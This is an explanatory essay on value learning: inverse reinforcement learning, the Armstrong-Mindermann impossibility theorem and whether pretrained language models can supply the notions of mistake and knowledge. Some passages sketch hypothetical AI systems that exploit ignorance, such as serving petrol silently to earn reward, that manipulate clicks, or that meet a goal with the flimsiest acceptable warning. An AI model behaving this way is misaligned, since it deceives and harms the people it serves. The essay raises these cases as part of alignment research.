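# Do language models' learned notions of mistakes and knowledge solve the definition problem in value learning?

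## Why a system that learns values must define "mistake" and "knowledge"

In value learning, an artificial intelligence system, called a value learner, works out what a person values from what the person does, says or approves of, and then acts on its conclusions. The idea appeals to researchers because human values are hard to write down by hand. *What is ambitious value learning?* points out that even small errors in a hand-written specification can lead to bad results. Machine learning, given suitable data, is good at finding the right hypothesis among a vast number of possibilities.

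The standard technique is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which scores outcomes or acts, and searches for behaviour that scores well. The inverse version starts from the behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the pitfalls of the method, set it out in Bayesian terms. Suppose a person faces situations s₁, s₂ and so on, and chooses acts a₁, a₂ and so on. Then for any candidate reward function R:

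P(R | acts) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

The formula makes a reward function more credible when someone with those wants would probably have acted as this person did. Each term of the form P(a | s, R) is a claim about the person's planner, which is the process, flaws included, that produces behaviour from a reward function. If the planner in the formula is wrong, the inferred wants will usually be wrong too.

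Filan (2020), introducing an interview with the researcher Rohin Shah, notes that people don't pursue their goals optimally, so the easiest assumption, that they do, is wrong. Filan adds that nobody can simply code in the exact way people fall short, because nobody knows it.

A system that copies a person instead of inferring their values is fine for some purposes, but it repeats the person's errors. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that even a perfectly accurate model of a human gets a system only as far as mimicking a human. Any improvement on mimicry has to come from a model of the person's mistakes, which Christiano calls "the main affair", because that model determines which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to throw out.

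### The party and the petrol

Two examples show what such a model has to get right. Owain Evans, who has worked on inverse reinforcement learning for years, gave the first to Davey (2018) in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*. You promise to clean the house, but a friend invites you to a party at the last minute and you can't resist. Evans asks, "Is this a bias, or your value of living for the moment?"

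The answer changes what a helpful system should do. If going to the party was a lapse, the system might remind you of the promise next time, or help you turn the invitation down. If it expressed something you value, the reminders are nagging, and the system should perhaps hire a cleaner. Yet both readings fit what you did equally well. *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* has the same structure in miniature: a person whose bids drift towards a number they have just heard may have an anchoring bias, or may simply enjoy naming numbers they heard recently, and the bids come out identical. (An impossibility theorem extends the point to behaviour in general.)

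The second story comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Internal and external reasons*. A man wants a gin and tonic and mistakes the petrol in front of him for gin. Suppose he mixes it with tonic and raises the glass. A value learner that assumes his beliefs are true will infer that he wants to drink petrol. One that recognizes the false belief will correctly infer that he wants gin. Williams distinguishes the man's desire to drink what is in the bottle, which exists only because of the false belief, from his desire to drink gin, which is real but which this drink won't satisfy.

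The stories are hard in different ways. With the drinker, the hard part is finding out what he believed. Once we know that, hardly anyone would dispute that he was about to make a mistake, and he would thank whoever stopped him. With the party, you may have known every relevant fact, and whether you made a mistake is still an open question.

### Kinds of error

Four kinds of error matter here, and they distort the evidence differently.

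Ignorance is the lack of a belief that would have mattered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* describes someone who doesn't know how thin the ice is and so has reason, as far as they can tell, to proceed with great caution, even if the ice is solid. A value learner that assumed they knew the thickness might conclude that they like walking slowly. Someone with a false belief holds a definite view that is wrong, as in the petrol example. The person's reasoning need not be at fault in either case. Williams says that the drinker acts rationally relative to his false belief.

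Random slips are failures of execution, such as hitting the wrong key. Much of inverse reinforcement learning treats all human error this way. It assumes noisy rationality, meaning that people choose better options more often and depart from the best one only at random. In the usual formula, the probability of choosing an act is proportional to e^(α × expected utility), where α measures how reliably the person picks well. If two options differ in expected utility by Δ, the person chooses the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−αΔ)), which is one half when α is zero and more than one half when α is positive. Under this assumption, given enough observations, the option a person chooses most often is the one they prefer.

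Systematic bias breaks that inference because it pushes choices in the same direction every time. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit and regretting each cigarette. More data on this person's behavior strengthens the wrong conclusion that they prefer smoking to quitting.

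Their main example of a bias is hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of a reward by something like 1 + d, where d is the delay in days. Offered $100 now or $110 tomorrow, such a person compares 100 with 110/2 = 55 and takes the $100. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31, the same person compares 100/31 ≈ 3.23 with 110/32 ≈ 3.44 and chooses the $110. When day 30 arrives, the person switches back to the $100. Hyperbolic discounting is one possible explanation for the party. If it is right, you would have chosen the clean house a week earlier.

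A simulation by Steinhardt and Evans shows how much a wrong assumption about mistakes can distort the values a model infers. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. Two models were given the same behaviour and differed only in the errors they allowed for. After six days of delay, the model that allowed only for random noise assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. The model that also allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to that.

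Real acts aren't labeled with these kinds. Steinhardt and Evans mention a person who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective. The person may believe it works or may have picked up the wrong pill. They may also want the side effects, in which case they made no mistake.

People seem able to sort such cases to some extent. Evans and colleagues showed 50 subjects an agent who ate at a donut chain twice and at a vegetarian cafe once. On the cafe visit, the agent took a detour that looked like an effort to avoid temptation. Their model, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting, gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the cafe, while a version without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts. Among the subjects, 54% (±7 points) thought the agent preferred the cafe, which is compatible with an even split. This is decent evidence that people don't just count choices, but it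 only weakly suggests that they agree on what to do instead.

Two features of that experiment matter more than the percentages. The researchers wrote the bias into the model by hand, so the model could find only the errors they had thought of. They also judged inferences by whether they matched what human judges would say. Evans and colleagues list finding an alternative to that standard as a priority for later work.

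### Where a value learner needs the two notions

The most obvious use of "mistake" and "knowledge" is to decide which acts to discount as evidence of what someone values. The value learner should set aside the apparent taste for petrol, and it has to decide whether to set aside the party.

Asking people what they want and ignoring what they do still requires an assumption about mistakes. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, the post's author finds a model of mistakes in one such proposal. Under that model, anything people do might be mistaken, but what they say about how they want their lives to go is not. The person who had made the proposal replied that they were almost certainly mistaken about that too.

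A system also needs these notions to work out what a person would want if informed and free of bias. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster", among other conditions. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. If Fred knew this, he would ask for box B. The case of the petrol drinker is just as easy. But the more the imagined person differs from the actual one, the less obvious it is that we are still describing what the actual person wants. Yudkowsky calls this difference "distance" and measures it partly by how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Among humans, he would accept Fred's decision if Fred had heard the argument and still disagreed. Too broad a definition of "mistake" gives a system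 grounds to overrule people whenever it disagrees with them.

We would also like to forbid a system from profiting from what people don't know. Suppose a system earns its reward when customers accept the drinks it serves. It can earn that reward by handing over the petrol and keeping quiet, since the man takes the glass willingly. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* describes a more realistic case, arguing that algorithms which select social media content to maximize clicks will learn to manipulate people into clicking more predictably. A rule against this can't forbid every act that relies on information the other person lacks, or no doctor could treat anyone. It has to forbid only those acts that take advantage of a person not knowing something that matters, and that requires a usable notion of knowing.

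These uses conflict. *The dangers in algorithms* (2022) compares AI systems that have different amounts of information about human biases, behaviour and values, and concludes that an AI's knowledge of human irrationalities is more dangerous than its knowledge of human values. It recommends learning values directly, rather than learning biases first and then deducing values from behaviour. The worry is sensible, because a system that can recognize your weak moments in order to discount them can also exploit them. But it is hard to see how learning values directly could do entirely without a notion of mistake, since people can also be wrong in what they say or approve of.

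The definitional problem is that a value learner must apply notions such as "mistake", "bias" and "knowledge" as we intend them, and no one has precise definitions to give it. Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* starts from the observation that there is no satisfactory definition of human values, and "mistake" lacks one too. Christiano doubts that writing down how humans depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals would be any easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour. Nor can a system learn to distinguish people's mistakes from their goals just by predicting people more accurately. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task for the sake of a goal on day 100. A model that says this person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time but is wrong about what they value.

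### What pretraining changes

Much of the writing above predates capable language models, which give some reason to reconsider it. A pretrained language model has been trained to predict large amounts of text, before any further training for a particular task. Nobody gives it a definition of "mistake", but the text is full of people making mistakes, regretting them, excusing them and arguing over whether they were mistakes. A model predicts such passages better if it learns how people use the word. If a man in a story pours petrol into his tonic, believing it to be gin, distinguishing what he believes from what is in the glass helps a model a great deal in predicting the next paragraph.

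Developers already rely in a general way on the concepts that language models learn from human text. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) expect Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default because of the human text in its training. They ask the model to attend to a user's immediate desires, the deeper goals behind a request and the user's long-term wellbeing, while respecting the user's right to make their own decisions. They give examples but no formula for telling a user's mistakes from their choices.

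Developers typically build a reward model by collecting human judgements of a model's outputs, often by asking people which of two answers is better, and training a second model to score outputs as those people would. They then use the scores to train the first model or another one. The reward model is in effect a learned substitute for human approval, so the definition problem applies to it too. A rater who doesn't notice a false statement may prefer the answer that contains it, and the reward model cannot independently distinguish that preference from a considered one.

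Someone who says that language models have dissolved the definitional problem could mean at least three things.

The most modest claim is that models apply the words "mistake" and "knowledge" correctly in ordinary cases. A model given the petrol example responds that the man is making a mistake and doesn't know what he is drinking. Experiments can test this claim fairly directly.

A stronger claim is that a model's judgements can serve as a working definition. Whenever a value learner has to determine whether an act was a mistake, it uses the language model's judgement, and nobody has to supply anything more exact. This requires more than good performance on easy cases, because the model also has to give a verdict on the party, and we need a reason to accept that verdict. *Learning values, or defining them?* argues that many procedures presented as discovering a person's true reward function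 actually define it. If there is no prior fact about whether the party was a lapse, a model that labels it one is stipulating the answer rather than discovering it, though that may be acceptable.

The strongest claim is that the definition still holds when a system searches hard for whatever scores well by it. *Learning values versus learning knowledge* uses chocolate bars to explain why this might fail. An AI that only needs to understand people who talk about chocolate bars has every reason to get the concept right. If its goal is to create chocolate bars, and it is left to fill in the definition, it does better by choosing whatever is easiest to make and still fits the definition. Critics in the discussion below the post replied that this happens only if designers separate a system's goals from its growing knowledge, which they have no reason to do. The post's author answered that connecting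 the two doesn't guarantee that the words in the goal end up with the meaning we intended. In the petrol case, a system that may serve any drink so long as the language model judges that the customer knows what is in it has an incentive to find the smallest label, or the most confusing warning, that the model will accept as having told him.

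## Why behaviour alone cannot show which acts are mistakes

Going to the party may have been a lapse or an expression of what you value, and one evening's behaviour fits both readings. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that behaviour alone could never settle which is right, however long a system watched you and in however many situations. Their argument is the strongest reason to think the definitional problem is deep, because it holds even if the value learner has all the behavioural data there could be.

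### Any reward function fits any behaviour

A policy, written π, specifies what a person does in every situation they could face. A reward function R gives each act in each situation a score between −1 and 1. A planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy when

p(R) = π

and every compatible pair is a decomposition of the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the system knows π perfectly. It can already predict every act, including acts in situations that never come up, so further watching can't teach it anything. Its only remaining task is to choose the right pair.

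Their Theorem 1 has two halves. The first is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. One such planner returns π whatever reward function it receives. The second is that for every planner p, and every policy π that p can produce, some reward function R gives p(R) = π. This is true by the definition of what p can produce.

So behaviour puts no restriction at all on R. The man who mixes petrol with tonic may want gin, or petrol, or to be somewhere else entirely, and for each of these wants some planner would lead him to do exactly what he did. To use the Bayesian formula of Steinhardt and Evans without knowing the planner, the system has to average over planners:

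P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

Without a prior P(p) over planners, the left-hand side is undefined. Armstrong and Mindermann connect this to Hume's argument that no one can derive what ought to be from what is without further premises.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes one that remains even when the planner is known and noisily rational. Adding a bonus to the reward for entering a situation and subtracting it on leaving (with an adjustment for discounting) doesn't change the person's choices. The ranking of policies also stays the same, so a system that learns the altered reward still serves the person well. Not knowing the planner is worse, because the candidate reward functions then include direct opposites.

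A cautious system might try to act in a way that turns out tolerably whatever the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann take over a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues that limits how well this can work. Regret is the value that the best policy would achieve from situation s, minus the value that the actual policy achieves:

Reg(π, R)(s) = V\*(s) − V^π(s), with both values calculated under R

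For any policy π that the system adopts,

max over R of Reg(π, R)(s) ≥ ½ × (max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)(s))

In other words, under some reward function that the person might have, the system's loss is at least half the largest loss that any policy could have under any reward function. For example, suppose the system must choose between two dishes, each scored from −1 to 1. Serving the wrong dish loses at most 2, and a system that always serves the same dish risks losing that much. If it tosses a fair coin instead, its expected loss is at most 1, half the maximum, and no other strategy can guarantee a smaller expected loss.

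### A biscuit and an apple

Suppose a person chooses between a biscuit and an apple twice in one day, and eats the biscuit in the morning and the apple in the evening. The morning's choice doesn't affect the evening's, so we can work out the regret of each act separately. Regret is the best score available at that moment minus the score of what the person ate, and an act with positive regret is a mistake.

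Armstrong and Mindermann describe three ways to split any policy into a planner and a reward function, and they call these pairs degenerate. The indifferent pair combines a reward function that is zero everywhere with a planner that produces the policy regardless of the reward. The greedy pair gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and its planner picks the act with the highest immediate reward. The negated greedy pair gives −1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and its planner picks the act with the lowest immediate reward, so the behaviour is the same.

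A commonsense pair of reward function and planner might be that the person wants to eat apples (apple 1, biscuit 0) but is weak in the morning, so the planner picks the biscuit in the morning and the apple in the evening. Negating both the reward function and the planner gives the same behaviour, but now the person prefers biscuits and the mistake is eating the apple in the evening.

| Decomposition | Scores | Planner | Regret of biscuit | Regret of apple | Mistakes |
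|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Same acts whatever the scores | 0 | 0 | None |
| Greedy | 1 for each act done, 0 otherwise | Picks the highest | 0 | 0 | None |
| Negated greedy | −1 for each act done, 0 otherwise | Picks the lowest | 1 | 1 | Both |
| Commonsense | Apple 1, biscuit 0 | Lowest in the morning, highest in the evening | 1 | 0 | The biscuit |
| Negated commonsense | Apple −1, biscuit 0 | Highest in the morning, lowest in the evening | 0 | 1 | The apple |

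(A footnote in the paper gives the regret of the negated greedy pair as −1 at each step. That is the reward. By the paper's own definition the regret is 0 − (−1) = 1.)

Two acts allow four verdicts about which are mistakes. All four appear in the table, and each is consistent with everything the person did. A helpful system would act differently depending on which row it used. Under the commonsense pair, it might offer an apple at breakfast. Under the negated version, it would offer a biscuit at night, and under the negated greedy pair, it would try to stop the person from eating whatever they reached for.

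The greedy pair looks sensible here, since many people like biscuits in the morning and apples in the evening. It looks less sensible when we extend it to a whole life, because it implies that the person wanted every typing error they ever made and that the man in Williams's story wanted the petrol.

### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

When several hypotheses fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. Preferring the simplest decomposition by this measure does not eliminate contrived ones.

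Anyone who has a compatible pair can get the policy from it with one more instruction, "apply p to R". So the policy is never much more complex than the simplest pair that fits it. It's also easy to go from the policy to a degenerate pair. For the indifferent pair, wrap the policy in a planner that ignores its input and attach a reward of zero. For the greedy pair, write a reward function that runs the policy and returns 1 if the act matches, then attach a planner that picks the highest score. For the negated greedy pair, add two minus signs. If these instructions cost at most c bits in total, then

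K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest compatible pair) + c

whatever the simplest compatible pair may be.

The size of c depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the right pair and every other pair takes millions of characters. Simplicity would then select the right pair, but only because the designer already knew the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, those that can express the conversions above briefly. Nobody has a settled general account of which languages are reasonable. Still, the requirement is modest, because picking the highest-scoring act takes little more than a loop in most languages, and a language that needed a long program for it would be a poor choice for measuring simplicity.

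Other measures of simplicity don't single out the right pair either. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help, because the indifferent pair takes barely longer to run than the policy itself. Requiring only the reward function to be simple still allows the indifferent pair, since no reward function is simpler than zero, and requiring only the planner to be simple still allows the greedy pair, whose planner is about as simple as a planner can be. Some people have suggested that the planner and the reward function should be about equally complex, but one can meet that requirement by using the indifferent pair in half of all situations and the greedy pair in the other half. Armstrong has since conceded that two bits of information would exclude the three degenerate pairs. He worries that slightly less degenerate pairs would take their place, and that a designer who had excluded those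 too would have specified the right pair by hand.

Negation causes a further difficulty. If (p, R) is compatible with the policy, so is (−p, −R), and in a reasonable language the two have about the same complexity. Even if a value learner had narrowed the candidates to the right pair and its negation, it could not use simplicity to choose between them.

### Whether the right pair is complex

The inequality shows that the degenerate pairs are almost as simple as the simplest pair. Favouring simplicity misleads us only if the pair we would endorse is also much more complex than the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that it is, because a formal account of which pairs match human judgement would probably solve the whole problem.

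A pair that matched human judgement would have to be very detailed. In an experiment on anchoring by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. The planner in such a pair would have to specify how strong this effect is for a particular person, and make it stronger for chocolate than for wine, because the pair determines a regret for every situation. Under the indifferent and greedy pairs, all of those regrets are zero. People make such judgements easily, but Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to social skill, which also feels simple but is very hard to program.

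The policy is complex too, so they also need to show that the right pair contains information that the policy lacks. They point out how much human judgements vary between cultures, within a culture (they cite disagreement over the Allais paradox), and even within one person, whose account of their own values can change with the order of the questions. A decomposition therefore reflects the background of whoever made it and how the issue was put to them. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* states that biases and preferences together contain more information than behaviour does, so the extra information must come from somewhere else.

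Armstrong and Mindermann's last piece of evidence is that people have long looked for a simple way to infer wants from behaviour and haven't found one. The most explicit attempt is economists' theory of revealed preference, which infers people's wants from their choices by assuming that they choose rationally. This works tolerably well except when someone fails at what they were trying to do. Armstrong and Mindermann treat the failure of this long search as an indication, not proof.

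The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks that these arguments prove too much. Physicists explain the history of the universe, E, with laws L and initial conditions C such that L(C) = E. This problem also has degenerate explanations. The universe might have begun as an empty void whose only law is that E then happens, or the initial conditions might have contained all of E, with laws that do nothing. Both explanations are short to write once we have E. Yet most of us don't conclude that simplicity is useless, even in principle, for finding the laws of physics.

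He also points out a gap, which appears if the shortest program for a person's policy works by computing the right planner and applying it to the right reward function. Each degenerate pair has to contain the policy, so it would contain the right pair plus some extra code, and would be slightly longer. A search that started with the shortest programs would therefore find the right pair first. The right pair's complexity is no objection, because the policy may be equally complex. Neither is the extra information the pair contains, because any particular way of generating a policy contains information that the policy lacks.

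Armstrong replied that a physicist with unlimited data and computing power would have nothing left to do, whereas someone who could predict a person perfectly would still have to decide which acts were mistakes. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* similarly argues that we should attribute preferences to people to find out what would satisfy them, which is a separate purpose from predicting them. Armstrong also argued that the right pair yields a complicated list of biases as well as the policy. The pair must therefore be longer than the policy unless the list can be derived from the policy in a short way, and nobody has found a short way to do this. Kokotajlo considers this argument circular.

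Kokotajlo is right that nobody has proved the point, since the published theorems are consistent with the right pair being the simplest of all. His reply on negation is weaker. He says that one can add two cancelling reversals to a theory in any field, and that a simplicity search reaches the version without them first. But a program that looks for the lowest score is as short as one that looks for the highest, and a table of scores takes up about as much room with the signs reversed, so it isn't obvious which version has the extra minus signs.

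He doesn't believe the hypothesis he defends. He expects the best theory of the brain to have many components that don't divide cleanly into a planner and a reward function. He also expects people to argue over which components a system should serve and which it should improve on. If he is right, the simplest account of someone's behaviour won't contain a list of their mistakes.

### Normative assumptions

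People often agree about what others want and when they make mistakes, even though the theorem applies to people as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions. A value learner would need them too, and the hope is that a small set, combined with data, would be enough.

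Listening to what people say doesn't remove the need for assumptions about how their wants lead to their actions, because speech is behaviour too. Whatever a person wanted, some way of turning wants into actions would lead them to say "I ought to be exercising".

Looking inside the person's head might help more. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice at a poker table with a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. If we could read her decision procedure, we could check whether she calls when her estimated chance of winning is above one half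 or below it. But we would first have to know that some quantity in her brain is her estimate of winning, which is a hard interpretation problem.

### Building assumptions in

Every method that learns what people want from their behaviour relies on normative assumptions, whether or not its designers call them that. Noisy rationality is one example. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) relies on a similar assumption, that players are at least approximately optimal.

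Evans and colleagues, who ran the donut-and-cafe experiment, replaced this assumption with a richer one. Their model jointly infers what the agent wants, what it believes, whether and how strongly it discounts hyperbolically, whether it foresees its own temptations, and how noisy its choices are. If an agent takes a long route to the vegetarian cafe and a nearby noodle shop is closed, the agent may be avoiding the donut shop, or may have set out for noodles without knowing about the closure. The model assigns a probability to each explanation. The researchers asked 71 people to explain episodes of this kind in their own words. Few gave an explanation that the model couldn't express, and the people and the model had the same three top-scoring explanations.

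The method avoids the theorem's result because it considers only a short list of planners, none of which aims for the worst outcome or follows a fixed script regardless of the reward. That restriction is sensible, but it came from the researchers, not the data, and a wrong list can do harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who allows two weeks for a paper, starts a month ahead and still misses the deadline. The student misjudged how long the work would take. A system that could explain this only by hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student could do it again.

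Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data, using a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This assumption isn't enough by itself, because the negated pair is just as consistent across tasks, so they tried two additions. In one version, the system learned the planner from tasks with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in other tasks. In the other, which had no known rewards, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then let the system adjust the planner and the reward together.

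They tested both on simulated agents moving around 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded squares. The twelve kinds of agent included optimal, short-sighted, overconfident and easily tempted ones, each with and without random noise. They scored each system by the share of the maximum reward it could collect if it planned perfectly for the reward it had inferred. On average across the twelve kinds, assuming an optimal agent gave 67.0% and assuming noisy rationality gave 79.7%. Learning the planner gave 89.5% with some known rewards and 86.4% without.

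That's a real gain, but the paper describes its findings as mixed because the neural network is an imprecise planner. The results for the optimal agent show this drawback. The last column shows how often each method predicted the agent's next move on new maps.

| Method (optimal agent) | Share of maximum reward | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner, assumed near-optimal | 98.1% | 25.7% |
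| Planner learned from known rewards | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Planner learned from an optimal start | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Planner learned without that start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

Without the optimal start, the network predicted the agent better than any other method but learned almost nothing about what the agent wanted. Theorem 1 should lead us to expect roughly this result. The useful information about the agent's wants came from assuming that it was nearly optimal, and better prediction didn't replace that assumption. The exact planner's low prediction score is partly explained by the fact that several moves are often equally good, which makes the agent's choice hard to predict.

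The comparison with the exact planner counts against learning less than it seems to, because the exact planner averaged only 71.9% over all twelve agents. It did very badly on some of the noisy ones. A more serious limitation is that Shah and colleagues tested no people. They needed agents whose true rewards they knew, and nobody has a record of a person's true rewards.

### When the assumptions are slightly wrong

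No model of human error will be exactly right, so it matters whether small inaccuracies in the model cause only small errors in the inferred values. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) construct a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model, yet whose inferred reward is badly wrong. The construction is contrived, since the person deviates from the model at exactly the acts that the system happens to observe. They also show that the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the error in the model, under a condition which implies, roughly, that raising the reward of chocolate never makes someone who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla.

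They also collected play from ten people in Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a craft onto a landing pad. The players misjudged gravity and tended to crash early. As the researchers changed their assumed model of the player from near-optimal play towards how these people played, the error in the inferred goal fell, with no sign of a sudden failure. This is encouraging, but the goal was a single number, the position of the pad. Hong and colleagues also assume that one reward function fits the data best, which sets aside the difficulty that Theorem 1 raises.

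Theoretical work by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate makes the problem look worse. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they worked out exactly which departures from the standard models of human behaviour make the inference fail. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measured the size of the failure on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies identically. If the system assumes even a slightly wrong discount rate, or is slightly wrong about how acts lead to outcomes, it can't guarantee an error below 0.5. But being wrong about the amount of random noise does no harm.

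They also prove that tiny errors in the observed behaviour can produce errors close to the maximum in the inferred reward. For example, under noisy rationality, someone who very slightly prefers apples to biscuits might choose apples 50.5% of the time, and someone who very slightly prefers biscuits might choose apples 49.5% of the time. These two people behave almost identically despite having opposite preferences. The error matters even though neither person cares much, because a system that maximizes the inferred reward pursues it equally hard whether the preference was faint or strong.

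These are worst-case results, and Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of them, as long as the true one isn't excluded. Hong and colleagues have better evidence about ordinary cases, at least in small tasks with a known goal. Neither set of results gives much reason for confidence in a system that has to learn what someone wants from life.

When the assumptions are good, errors can be informative. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes an agent near a dangerous hole, with prizes on the far side. A rational agent keeps away from the hole whatever the prizes are worth, so its behaviour reveals nothing about them. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger prize, so its behaviour shows which prize is larger. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) covers a narrower setting, in which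 a person makes yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. It gives conditions under which a system can recover exactly how the person weighs wrongly saying yes against wrongly saying no, even if they decide imperfectly.

In each of these cases the researchers know in advance what kind of error to expect. Nobody has a list of the errors to expect in human life in general. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that a system which already understood human concepts might not need one, because it might be enough to point the system to a body of psychological studies and tell it to treat their findings as broadly correct.

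## The case that pretrained models already supply the definitions

Human writing may already supply the normative assumptions that behaviour can't. People express these assumptions all the time without meaning to, and language models learn from what people write. Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone isn't enough, has made this argument himself, so it doesn't rest on a misreading of their theorem.

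### From shared assumptions to a trained model

Armstrong's *Figuring out what Alice wants* considers an agent that wants love but acts exactly like one that wants money. The theorem permits such an agent, and its behaviour would never reveal the difference. But it doesn't fit our ordinary model of humans, and we would never interpret a neighbour that way. People make many assumptions when they interpret each other, and these assumptions vary little from person to person. Armstrong therefore calls value learning "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". Designers needn't derive the assumptions from first principles if they can extract the ones people already use.

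People reveal these assumptions when they talk about what they have done. *Normative assumptions*, another of Armstrong's essays, starts with regret. Someone who says "I shouldn't have done that!" gives us reason to think they wanted the opposite. We learn more from "Why didn't I stop to think?", because the speaker is faulting the decision as well as its result. Other remarks carry similar information. "I'd have come if I'd known" identifies the missing fact that mattered. "Don't shop when you're hungry" describes a bias and what triggers it. A novelist who lets the reader know that a letter is forged, while the heroine trusts it, has to keep the heroine's beliefs separate from the facts for the rest of the plot.

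Some of these assumptions are too subtle for a list of biases. Armstrong argues that rationality is mainly a theory about what shouldn't matter, and he varies the anchoring experiment to show this. In the usual version, an irrelevant number raises people's offers, and almost everyone calls that a bias. Armstrong bets that buyers would also pay more if the seller complimented them than if the seller insulted them, and he places this somewhere between a bias and reasonable behaviour. If the seller also broadcasts the exchange, Armstrong considers the same response perfectly rational. In all three versions, something other than the product changes the price. We judge them differently because we think people care about insults and public humiliation but not about random numbers.

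A reader of the essay made a similar point about money pumps, which are series of trades that drain money from someone with inconsistent preferences. Economists use them to demonstrate irrationality, but a person who enjoyed the trading would just be paying for a pleasure. We call the trader irrational because making such trades for pleasure isn't the sort of thing people care about.

Suppose someone writes to an advice columnist that they promised to clean the house and went to a party instead. If the letter continues "and I've felt sick about it all week", the columnist will probably write about keeping promises. If it continues "and it was the best night of my year", the reply is more likely to be about sharing out the chores. To predict the reply well, a model must respond to whatever separates these letters, even though nobody has labelled either one as a lapse. The same distinction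 helps with predicting court reports, apologies, biographies and arguments between flatmates, so a model that lacked it would predict a great deal of text badly. This is a good reason to expect models to learn something close to the human notion of a lapse, though experiments are needed to show how close.

Finally, a designer must be able to use what the model has learned. Before language models were much good at this, Armstrong's *Learning human preferences* (2020) described an optimistic scenario in which a designer labels a few examples, such as "the anchoring bias, as illustrated in this scenario, is a bias", and an algorithm generalizes from them to its own categories of preference, belief and bias. With a pretrained model, the designer may need only the word for a category, such as "bias". *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences* argues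 that the models have absorbed descriptions of human normative assumptions along with the rest of human text, and that we can elicit those assumptions and use them to work out people's goals.

A sceptic objected to this last step soon after OpenAI released GPT-3, an early large language model. The sceptic pointed out that a detailed physical simulation of some people would contain everything there is to know about their values, but we still wouldn't know where in it to look, and better prediction wouldn't help. A critic replied that engineers routinely take what a model has learned for one purpose and adapt it to another with little trouble. The critic could see the objection working only if human values were an unnatural category, like "tasty ice cream flavours", which is harder to pick out from examples than "dog" because everyone draws the boundary in a different place.

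Whether something is a "mistake" seems to be partly a matter of common agreement and partly a matter of taste. People will agree about the petrol example almost as readily as they agree about what counts as a dog, while the party example is closer to a preference for ice cream. A language model has an advantage over the physical simulation because people already have a word for the notion and the model takes words as input.

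### What the theorem still requires

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long worked on value learning, doubted that the impossibility result mattered in practice. Armstrong reports Russell's example in *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*. Garry Kasparov won a game against the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997, and it would be ridiculous to suppose that he was trying to lose and won by mistake.

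Armstrong agrees that it would be ridiculous, and says that we know this from the context. If Kasparov were playing his young daughter at home for 700,000 Monopoly dollars, we would no longer assume that he was playing as well as he could. Monopoly dollars and US dollars are both colourful pieces of paper, so a system given only the moves and the paper would have no basis for treating the two games differently. A language model has been trained on enough text about money, fathers and chess champions to distinguish the two games.

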